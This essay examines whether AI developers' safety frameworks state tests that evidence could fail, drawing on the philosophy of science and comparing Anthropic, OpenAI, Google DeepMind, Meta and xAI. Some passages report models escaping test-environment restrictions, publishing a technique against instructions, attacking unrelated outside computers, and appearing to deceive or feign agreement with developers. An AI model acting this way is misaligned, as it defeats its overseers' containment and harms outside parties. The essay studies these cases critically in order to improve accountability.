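# How AI developers hold their safety commitments: as expectations that evidence can revise, or as doctrines shielded from it

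## What it means to hold a safety commitment as an expectation or as a doctrine

A safety commitment is any published statement of what an AI developer will do, or refrain from doing, to keep its systems safe. Companies that build the most capable systems publish commitments on how they will test a new model for dangerous abilities, which safeguards they will add if they find any, and when they would delay a release.

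Every safety commitment rests on beliefs. A developer may believe that its tests would catch a dangerous ability, that its safeguards would stop a determined criminal, or that the world is better off if a careful company builds the technology than if it leaves the field to others. The developer holds such a belief as an expectation if it has stated a result that would lead it to change or abandon the belief, and as a doctrine if it will not name any result that would count against it. Two companies can publish identically worded commitments, with one holding its commitment as an expectation and the other as a doctrine. Telling them apart requires checking what each company said beforehand about unwelcome results and what it did when they came.

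### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Developers gather most of their commitments in a safety framework, a document setting out how a company assesses and limits severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2023) produced the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19 of that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which committed any company without a framework to publish one.

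The December 2025 edition of METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve published frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Nine contain capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Eight give conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. Legislators and regulators have since taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

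The typical commitment in a framework is conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person, in conversation, well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer may offer a model with this ability only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because a thief could use the weights to remove the model's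 refusals. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

The ideal experiment for finding out whether a model has crossed the line would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can have volunteers do comparable laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, so in 2024 developers mostly relied on chemistry and biology questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions probably can't help a novice make the weapon, but one that does well may or may not be able to.

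Karnofsky adds that a low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly, and a high score may only mean that the model had memorised similar problems. Both are good reasons to doubt a test, but a developer that dislikes a result can nearly always cite one of them.

### When a result counts against a belief

Philosophers of science have argued about this difficulty for more than a century, mostly with physics in mind. Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, traces his interest in it to Vienna in 1919, where he worked for a while with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler explained human conduct by feelings of inferiority. Popper once described a child's case that did not seem to fit the theory, and Adler easily explained it, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience.

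Popper came to think that Adler's theory was weak because it could explain any behavior. If one man pushed a child into the water to drown it and another gave his life trying to save the child, the theory's explanation was that both felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Since no behavior could have contradicted the theory, none supported it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, which hardly anyone would otherwise have expected. If the astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a good theory rules things out, and that a confirmation should count only if the theory ran a risk of failing.

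An AI developer can easily end up in Adler's position. Suppose it believes that its safety process works. If a year goes by without a serious incident, it takes this as proof. If there is an incident and its monitoring finds it, it takes that as proof too. If the developer didn't say beforehand what sort of incident would mean that the process does not work, it has learned nothing about the process in either case. It lacks a stated test: an observation that it has said in advance would show a safety claim false or a threshold crossed.

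A stated test isn't enough, because nobody ever tests a claim by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed this out before Popper's lecture, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Newton had supposed that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his system implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's measurements showed that it travels more slowly. Duhem says that, strictly speaking, this did not refute the projectile hypothesis. Newton's followers had needed several further assumptions about how matter attracts and repels light to predict its speed, and any of these might have been the false one. The physicist learns that at least one assumption in the group is wrong, in Duhem's words, "but the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

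The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that a person can hold on to any statement by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, if need be by dismissing contrary evidence as a hallucination. He also argued the converse, that no statement is immune to revision.

These secondary beliefs are auxiliary assumptions, and safety tests rely on many of them. When a model does something alarming in a test, the developer can give up the claim that the model is safe. It can instead say that someone set up the test incorrectly, that the model had worked out that it was being tested, or that no real user would behave as the testers did. Any of these explanations may be true. Because logic never forces the developer to reject its main claim, an outsider learns very little from the fact alone that a safety claim has survived a bad result.

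Duhem thought that scientists rely on good sense to decide when to abandon a theory. After Foucault's measurement, the physicist Biot stopped defending the projectile theory, although he could have kept repairing it indefinitely without contradicting himself. Duhem admits that good sense is vague and that both sides of a dispute will claim it. He also thought that passions and interests cloud it more than anything else does. He had in mind the vanity of physicists too fond of their own systems, but a company with a product to sell also has a financial interest.

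Imre Lakatos (1973), in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, offers a standard that is easier to apply. Lakatos thought that Popper had underrated how stubborn good scientists are. When a fact contradicts a theory, they keep its "hard core" of central claims and adjust a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. Some of the greatest successes in physics came about this way. Lakatos judged such adjustments by whether they led to new predictions. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a follower of Newton may propose that an unseen planet is pulling it. This protects the theory, but it also lets him calculate where the unseen planet is, which anyone with a telescope can check. Lakatos contrasts this with the Marxists of his day, who in his account explained each failed prediction afterwards without predicting anything new. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he states the standard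 formally, accepting a theory only if it has "corroborated excess empirical content over its predecessor". This means that the revised theory has to predict things the old one did not, and some of those predictions have to come true.

This applies fairly directly to AI developers. Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment and the developer blames a configuration error. If the developer fixes the error, predicts that the model will stay inside for the next hundred runs, and commits to publishing the results, others can check its explanation. If it only fixes the error, it has explained the failure without making a new prediction that could prove the explanation wrong.

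Lakatos's tolerance applies less well to AI companies. He held that sticking with a failing programme is not dishonest as long as one keeps the record public, and that a young programme may need decades before it predicts anything. His favourite success is Halley's comet, which returned on schedule after seventy-two years. A company that releases new models every few months, and whose mistakes might be catastrophic, can't reasonably ask for that much patience. The requirement of a public record does apply, and it matters more here than in physics, where rival laboratories can usually repeat the experiment.

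A different problem arises when nobody wrote down a test in advance. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines what a person in 2020 would have listed as grounds for a pause in AI development, including models that appear to deceive or that feign agreement with their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, and that companies should therefore pause as though they had promised to. But a trigger chosen after the event is as easy to tailor as an excuse made up after it. A developer could fairly reply that it never agreed to this list, though only because it wrote no list of its own.

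### Promises and beliefs

All of this concerns beliefs, but a safety commitment is also a promise. Much confusion about safety frameworks comes from treating whether a developer's belief is true and whether it kept its promise as the same question.

A promise may rightly be hard to change, since its purpose is to bind. Suppose a company promises to delay a release if its safeguards are not ready. On most days this costs nothing. It matters on the day when the safeguards are late, the model is finished and a competitor has just released its own, and on that day the company will have no shortage of reasons for thinking the delay unnecessary. If the promise gives way to those reasons, it was never much of a promise. (Hard to change doesn't mean impossible. If the danger turns out never to have existed, the public can reasonably let the company off.)

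That reason does not justify making a belief hard to change, because people rely on the company's filter itself rather than on the company's continued belief that it works.

A company can hold firmly to its promises and still be open to evidence, while another may rewrite its framework every few months without reconsidering the beliefs behind it. When a company loosens a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 by removing its pledge to pause, it may be responding to something it learned or protecting a belief it refuses to doubt, and outsiders can't tell which from the change alone.

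A small case from Anthropic's review of its policy's first year shows that a company can revise a promise without testing its beliefs about danger. The company had committed to running evaluations every three months, and it finished one round three days late. It reported the lapse, said that the extra days had made for better evaluations, and lengthened the interval to six months. One of the general lessons it drew, that its policies needed more flexibility, was about promises. The missed deadline was evidence only against the belief that three months was a workable interval. Anthropic also said that its lapses had posed minimal risk, but the missed deadline was not evidence for or against that.

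If-then commitments depend unusually little on what the people making them believe, which is part of their appeal. Karnofsky observes in the Carnegie Endowment piece that people who think a dangerous ability is imminent and people who think it may never arrive can accept the same commitment. The first group expects important safeguards soon, while the second expects to run some tests and do little else. As a result, a company's signature on the commitment doesn't show what the company believes, let alone whether it would change its mind.

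### Firm and loose promises, revisable and fixed beliefs

A promise is firm if an outsider could tell that the developer had broken it. It is loose if the wording leaves that to the developer's own judgement, or if it contains a wide exception clause, meaning wording that lets the developer depart from the commitment in named circumstances, such as a competitor's release. The frameworks of 2024 differed on this. OpenAI's allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or below on its risk scale once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind's did not specify which safeguards went with which threshold, and left the company to choose case by case. (Both companies have revised their frameworks since.)

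A promise can be firm or loose, and a belief can be revisable or fixed, which makes four combinations. We can compare them using a hypothetical developer that relies on a filter to keep its chatbot from giving weapons advice and believes the filter works.

A developer can make a firm promise about when it will release a model and still be willing to revise its belief that the model's filter works. For example, it might promise not to release the model until outside testers have spent two hundred hours failing to get past the filter, and say in advance that a single success will mean the filter is inadequate. If a tester gets through in hour 140, the developer holds the model back and says it was wrong about the filter.

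In another case, the developer keeps its promise but won't revise its belief that the filter works. When the tester gets through in hour 140, the developer insists that the tester was lucky. It still holds the model back, because it promised to do so regardless of its opinion. The public has the same protection as before, at least for now. The harm comes later, because the developer won't repair a filter that it thinks is fine, and it will come to see the promise as a rule that keeps a safe product off the market.

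A developer with a loose promise and a revisable belief says only that it "aims" to test the filter "where practicable", but it publishes a forecast that testers will not get past the filter in two hundred hours. When one gets through in hour 140, the developer publishes the result, admits the filter is worse than it thought, and releases the model anyway. This is bad conduct, but customers and regulators know the truth about the filter and can act on it.

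The remaining developer combines a loose promise with a fixed belief. It promises "appropriate safeguards" and considers its filter appropriate. When a tester gets past the filter in hour 140, the developer calls the test unrealistic and releases the model. Six months later a customer gets past the filter too, and the developer says the customer was exceptionally skilled.

A reader of safety frameworks should worry about this last developer before the others, because it has neither a firm promise to restrain it nor a revisable belief to correct it. A firm promise would restrain it even if it were wrong about its own product, and a revisable belief would at least get the bad news out. The two defects also reinforce each other, because the developer relies on the belief it refuses to test when it decides what "appropriate" means in its promise. The problem is also hard to see from outside.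 By the developer's own account, it has broken no promise and no result has ever refuted its belief, so its record looks spotless. The record of the developer that admitted its filter was faulty looks worse, even though that developer has told the public much more.

There is a serious case for loose promises, because the science of testing AI models is young and a company that commits to a precise number may find in a year that it chose the wrong one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a passage in which Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on roughly these grounds, citing the need for flexibility while understanding of the risks is still "nascent and evolving". This seems a good reason to leave room in a promise, and it may often be decisive. But it only supports a developer that expects to learn something. A company contradicts itself if it calls the science too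 immature to bind it and, in the same document, treats the adequacy of its safeguards as beyond question.

Real developers are rarely so pure. The same company may make a firm promise about biological weapons and a loose one about cyberattacks, and may be open to correction about its tests while treating its reasons for building AI at all as settled. The judgement therefore has to go commitment by commitment, in these steps:

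1. Take the commitment apart, and separate the promise from the beliefs that justify it.
2. Read the stated test: what observation would count, who decides whether it has occurred, and which exception clauses apply.
3. Ask whether the test could have failed, that is, whether a false claim would probably have failed it.
4. Read the revisions, and ask of each whether it added something that evidence could contradict or only absorbed a failure.
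5. Look for commitments that lapsed without any announced revision.
6. Compare what the developer claimed before an incident with what it changed afterwards.
7. Weigh the incentives that the developer had to defend the commitment, revise it or blur it.

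## Separating the promise from the beliefs that justify it

A reader can separate a promise from the beliefs that justify it by asking why keeping the promise would make anyone safer. Each answer is a belief, and the reader can then ask what would refute it. The hypothetical developer described earlier promises not to release its chatbot until outside testers have spent two hundred hours failing to get past its filter. Keeping this promise protects the public only if the testers are about as skilled as real criminals, customers get the same filter that the testers attacked, and nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter. If a criminal got past the filter in the first week after release, that would be strong evidence against the belief about the testers' skill, and a theft would refute the belief about security. The developer could state in advance, when it makes the promise,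 that either event would count against its beliefs.

Other beliefs are about how people will respond to the promise. A company may think that its staff will work faster on safeguards if a release depends on those safeguards, or that competitors will copy the promise. These beliefs are harder to test, because nobody can see what the staff or the competitors would have done without the promise.

### The four beliefs behind Anthropic's 2023 policy

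When Anthropic announced the rewritten version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it listed four beliefs about how people would respond to the policy and judged that two had worked out and two had not. It calls these beliefs the policy's theory of change, meaning the ways it had hoped the policy would affect the company and the world.

One belief was that the policy would force progress inside Anthropic, and the company says it did. The policy required more capable models to have a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that to comply, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It switched the safeguards on in May 2025. The safeguards also had drawbacks. In a reply to a critic, which Zvi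 Mowshowitz reprinted in the newsletter thezvi in October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that biologists joke about how much the filters block and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

A company under no obligation might well have done less. But Anthropic also reports that some other companies, which its policy did not bind, have built similar classifiers. Anthropic takes this as a sign of its influence, but it could equally mean that companies build such classifiers anyway once their models know enough biology. In that case, the policy had less effect than Anthropic thinks.

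Anthropic still relies on this belief. Its new policy comes with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals, which Anthropic justifies by saying that the old policy got many departments to work together, as with ASL-3. But ASL-3 was a condition for launching models, and its success doesn't yet show that the roadmap's goals, which the company describes as nonbinding, will have the same effect. Anthropic could test this by stating now what share of the goals it expects to meet on time and what it will conclude if it falls short.

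Anthropic also believed its policy would start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to improve their safeguards. It counts this as a success too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks, it says, and governments have begun to require such documents by law.

This shows that frameworks spread, but METR and the organisers of the Seoul summit promoted them too. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach likewise objects that similar frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them. The evidence also falls short of the belief, which was that the race would improve safeguards. Apart from the classifiers, Anthropic is counting documents. In 2023 it could have named an expensive safeguard, a date, and the number of rivals it expected to have that safeguard by then.

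Some later evidence is better. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same access to AI companies' systems as employees have. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would adopt such evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A rival had therefore promised to copy a specific and inconvenient practice, though it had not yet done so.

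Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also quotes Amodei on how he thinks the race works. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Asking the recruits and those companies could test this claim. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that applicants who want to fit in will name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

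The remaining two beliefs proved largely wrong. Anthropic had hoped that capability thresholds would create consensus about risk. When a model reached one, the company would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says this mostly didn't happen, because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, the results stayed ambiguous even after a long laboratory trial. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but a company unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to act. It admits that it had wrongly expected the thresholds to be much clearer.

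Anthropic had also hoped for help from governments. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft by a hostile state, are probably beyond any single company. Anthropic expected that by the time its models needed these safeguards, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would coordinate. It reports that governments have moved slowly, that policy has turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that efforts on safety have made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

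Strictly speaking, the belief about governments had not yet failed when Anthropic restructured its policy. It concerned what would happen once models reached the higher levels, and Anthropic says it made the change before they did. Acting early may have been wise, but Anthropic also kept the underlying conviction. It says effective government engagement is still necessary and achievable, though only as a long-term project. That may be right, but without a date or a sign to look for, no amount of government inaction could show it to be wrong. Later events have pointed both ways. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to slow down within 48 hours of its appearance in September 2026, and that within 72 hours the US President had called fear of AI a "hoax".

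In its assessment, Anthropic cites no test that it had stated in 2023 for any of the four. It describes all four as hopes, in an account that it calls rough and that it wrote after the results were in. It was therefore judging its own work and was free to choose which evidence counted.

Anthropic still deserves credit for the two failing grades, which a company holding the beliefs as doctrine would not have given. But it used the grades as reasons to drop its pledge to pause, which made its position easier, and an admission is more convincing when it leaves a company with more to do. On this evidence, Anthropic can revise such beliefs, but it did not hold them as expectations in 2023 because it had not stated a test for them.

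### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

The beliefs behind the policy depend on a broader one, that developers who care about safety should build the most advanced AI themselves. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the full argument. The most serious problems may appear only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects convincing evidence of the danger to come only from work on them. It also says that access to another company's model isn't enough for much of this research, so a safety-minded organisation has to build its own.

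Anthropic acknowledges that research meant to make AI safe may speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

Parts of the argument could turn out false. For example, if researchers working on small or rented models found most of the methods that later protected large ones, that would cast doubt on the claim that safety research needs a frontier company. Anthropic did not say how much evidence of this kind would change its mind.

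Anthropic described three ways the future might go, with a role for itself in each. In the optimistic scenario, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient, and Anthropic helps bring the benefits of AI sooner. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but enough work can prevent it, so Anthropic looks for safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so Anthropic gathers evidence of this and warns others.

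Anthropic thus has a reason to have been at the frontier whichever scenario is true. This makes the belief hard to refute, because even if AI safety turned out to be impossible, learning that would have been a reason to go there. But Anthropic also says that in the pessimistic scenario the world must not develop very advanced AI at all. If its techniques for making AI safe kept failing, that would be a sign that this scenario is true and that Anthropic would have to stop.

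Anthropic never said how much failure would be enough, and it warned that the sign might be hard to read. The worst scenario may look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, since a model that passes very hard safety tests may be safe or may be pretending to be. Anthropic hoped to tell the two apart through interpretability research, which examines a model's internals to work out what it is computing. It said everyone should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until there is enough evidence to the contrary. This is a better position than Adler's because Anthropic warned in advance that good test results would not settle the matter, but the warning does not specify what evidence would.

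Evidence has since changed Amodei's view of how fast to build AI, but not his view of whether Anthropic should build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the preceding months had convinced him that investing in safety was not enough and that the industry must slow its progress. According to Outlook India, his reasons included that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that AI agents in one incident had behaved in ways their developers had not intended. In the same essay, he repeats that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

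Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and that people are wrong to treat it as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. This is surely true to some extent, but it also makes the case for building AI harder to refute. If things go badly, one can always blame careless building rather than the decision to build.

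In the same essay, as thezvi quotes it, Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes but that "our track record validates the overall strategy". He had described much of that record in his October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had listed actions he thought inconsistent with Anthropic's stated aims, including making deals for $500 billion of computing power and dropping its pledge to pause. Amodei responded by listing things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage, including supporting California's safety law when regulation was unpopular and keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

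These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but much weaker evidence that its strategy works. A company could give up revenue every year and still do more harm by speeding up the race than good by setting an example. Mowshowitz makes roughly this objection. He thinks Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better practices, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are inadequate.

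Evidence could settle some of the claims in this dispute. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepts, according to thezvi, that the company could have handled this better. In his reply he claims only that a company's example is hugely more effective if the company is at the frontier. We could test this by checking whether rivals copy safety practices about as often from companies that are not in the lead as from those that are. If they do, the case for being in front is much weaker.

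Another such claim is about the size of Anthropic's lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use up its lead on safety research. CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, but expects the lead to be less than a month when Anthropic needs to use it. Amodei says that Anthropic had a lead of several months in early 2026 and gave up a good part of it by holding back Mythos. If CA23 has understood the plan correctly, Anthropic could say how long a lead the plan needs and what it would do without one.

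### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its strategy iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems step by step and learning from how people use them. It justifies this strategy by the belief that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, as it argued in an early statement, *Our approach to AI safety*.

OpenAI gave a fuller argument in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive as a sudden leap. On that view, a developer should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, and OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects continuous progress. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, the company learns from releasing one how to make the next one safe, and deployment "aids rather than opposes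 safety".

The belief in continuous progress could be contradicted by a model that was suddenly far more dangerous than its predecessor, and the lessons of the predecessor wouldn't cover such a model. OpenAI says that it is open to being wrong about how progress will unfold, but it doesn't say how big a jump would show that it was wrong. It also says that if a model's risks were unacceptable even relative to its benefits, it would work on reducing the risks so that people could still have the benefits. For example, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release tools that the model had made.

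Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in this post. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the post tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right about the burden of proof, hardly any result could count against a release until after the harm had occurred.

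OpenAI has since had a chance to say what would count as evidence against iterative deployment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught, including getting around restrictions meant to confine it to its test environment. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

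There is a good argument for this conclusion. The tests missed the problem and careful use by a small group revealed it, which is how iterative deployment is meant to work. But if the model had behaved well, OpenAI could also have said that gradual release was working, so OpenAI is in Adler's position.

OpenAI could avoid this by saying which failures would count against the strategy. An obvious candidate is a failure whose effects it can't reverse, since the strategy depends on being able to pause and roll back. In one of the incidents, the model published a technique outside the company against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other people were already using the technique, so the company could not undo the effects, though they did little damage.

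Harm before release would be an even greater problem, because a careful release schedule doesn't protect people from an unreleased model. The New Indian Express, citing METR's investigation, reports that in the summer of 2026, agents OpenAI was still testing attacked outside computers unrelated to their task.

### Meta's case for open models

Meta's strategy was once to publish the weights of its Llama models so that anyone could download and modify them. Mark Zuckerberg defended this in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because more people can examine them, and that if AI is widely available, large institutions can keep smaller malicious users in check. He also proposed judging harm by whether a model helps people do more damage than they could with information they can quickly find through a search engine.

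This baseline is close to a stated test, since a developer could run the kind of comparison Karnofsky describes and give the control group a search engine. But Zuckerberg did not say how large a difference would make him keep a model closed. The omission matters more for Meta than for OpenAI, because Meta cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them.

Meta has since acted as though the answer depends on the model. A year after the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without publishing the weights, and in August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Deciding model by model is sensible. But if openness makes AI safer, openness would seem to matter more for a more capable model, unless the argument no longer holds above some level of danger. Meta may have found such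 a level, or it may have wanted to keep a valuable product from competitors, but outsiders can't tell which because Meta hasn't stated a test for deciding which models to open.

### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, lists five assumptions. Four are that today's methods will continue to produce the most capable systems, that AI will not stop at human ability, that nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, and that AI may speed up its own development. The fifth is that abilities will grow roughly continuously as developers add computing power and research effort.

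The researchers explain what each assumption means for their plans. For instance, if AI can surpass people, people will need AI's help to supervise it. If very capable systems may arrive soon, it makes sense to prefer safeguards that developers can quickly add to their existing methods.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both assume continuous growth, but Google DeepMind specifies that growth is continuous relative to computing power and effort, so a small increase in these should not make abilities leap ahead. Abilities may still grow very fast from one month to the next if computing power and effort are also growing fast. The acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026 is therefore consistent with this assumption and with the one about AI speeding up its own development. A sudden leap from a slightly larger training run would contradict the continuity assumption. The researchers don't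 say how large the leap would have to be, so this isn't a full test, but critics know what to measure.

The assumption about dates can't be proved wrong, because it is only an admission of ignorance. It does no harm, since the researchers treat it as a reason to prepare early.

### Whether a strategic bet can have a test

A developer might reply that this standard is too demanding for a strategy. An astronomer can photograph another eclipse, but nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic, or with Llama closed. A strategy takes years to show results, and by then many other things will have affected them. A company that waited for decisive proof that it should exist would never start. In *Core views*, Anthropic describes its research plans as short-term bets that it is prepared to alter, and one could argue that nobody can be more open to evidence than that in a field this uncertain.

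The reply is correct that no single observation could establish that the world would have been safer without Anthropic. But a bet of this kind consists of smaller beliefs, many of which can be proved wrong separately. For example, when Anthropic assessed its policy, it could conclude that its thresholds had not created consensus, even though it had no second world for comparison.

Developers can also put numbers on uncertain beliefs. In a footnote to *Core views*, Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, while admitting that the estimate relied on intuition. It could have given similarly rough odds that its presence at the frontier would make its rivals safer, and then updated them in public. One bad year would not refute such odds, but readers could see whether Anthropic ever lowered them.

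The reply would also keep a developer from citing good results, since a strategy too large and slow for bad results to count against it is also too large and slow for good results to count in its favor. If Amodei used the reply to set aside unwelcome evidence, he could not also say that Anthropic's record validates its strategy. OpenAI could not use it and also say that a safety failure had reinforced iterative deployment. Both companies claim support from experience, so it is fair to ask what experience would have counted against their strategies.

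## Reading the stated tests: thresholds, judges and exceptions

Developers rarely state tests for their broad strategies, but the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks are tests of a narrower kind. Five questions help a reader judge such a test:

1. Would two outsiders with the same evidence agree on whether the triggering observation had occurred?
2. Is there a number or a date?
3. Who decides?
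4. What must the developer then do automatically?
5. What exceptions apply?

### The questions applied to OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each risk area it tracks. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and measures the assistance against the tools available in 2021.

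The fixed date is useful because, if OpenAI compared each model with everything already available, including last year's models, a long series of small additions might never cross the line. But two outsiders could still disagree about what counts as "meaningful", because the framework gives no figure for it. If a model raised novices' success rate on a harmless substitute task from 5 to 12 percent, one outsider might call that meaningful and the other might not.

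OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition shows which risks the framework covers, but not how much a model has to add to them. One Critical threshold for AI that improves itself is more exact. A model meets it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Outsiders could check this if they had OpenAI's internal records.

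OpenAI decides internally which safeguards a model needs. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of its board oversees the decisions.

At the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. At the Critical threshold, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This instruction is unusually plain, but OpenAI writes the specification that ends the halt. The framework separately requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI couldn't write the specification and then continue without protection. OpenAI would still judge whether those safeguards were sufficient.

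In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that much research involving OpenAI's Astra model was on hold until it met a tougher security standard. By then, OpenAI had decided to rewrite the framework because it had concluded that Astra might be Critical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any area. The framework's strictest rule was therefore under revision before OpenAI had formally applied it to any model.

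### The current frameworks compared

Other developers' frameworks differ on the same questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and xAI (2026) issued its latest framework at the end of June. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the elements of Meta's framework as of December 2025.

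| Framework | Triggering observation for biological and chemical weapons | Number or date | Who decides | What follows automatically | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | None in the threshold; a Risk Report every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic will "maintain or improve" its existing ASL-3 safeguards | It "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who adapt |
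| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Tools of 2021 as the baseline | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No deployment until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a rival's high-risk release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No figure; a world without generative AI as the baseline | The "appropriate governance function" | No general release until the remaining risk is acceptable | Weak safeguards on other companies' models can count in favour of release |
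| Meta (as of December 2025) | Includes rules for drawing out a model's full abilities | Sets how often to evaluate | Includes accountability rules | Includes conditions for halting development | Provides for updates to the framework |
| xAI (June 2026) | No stated level of ability | A full risk assessment at least once a year | No named person or body | xAI will "only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | None stated |

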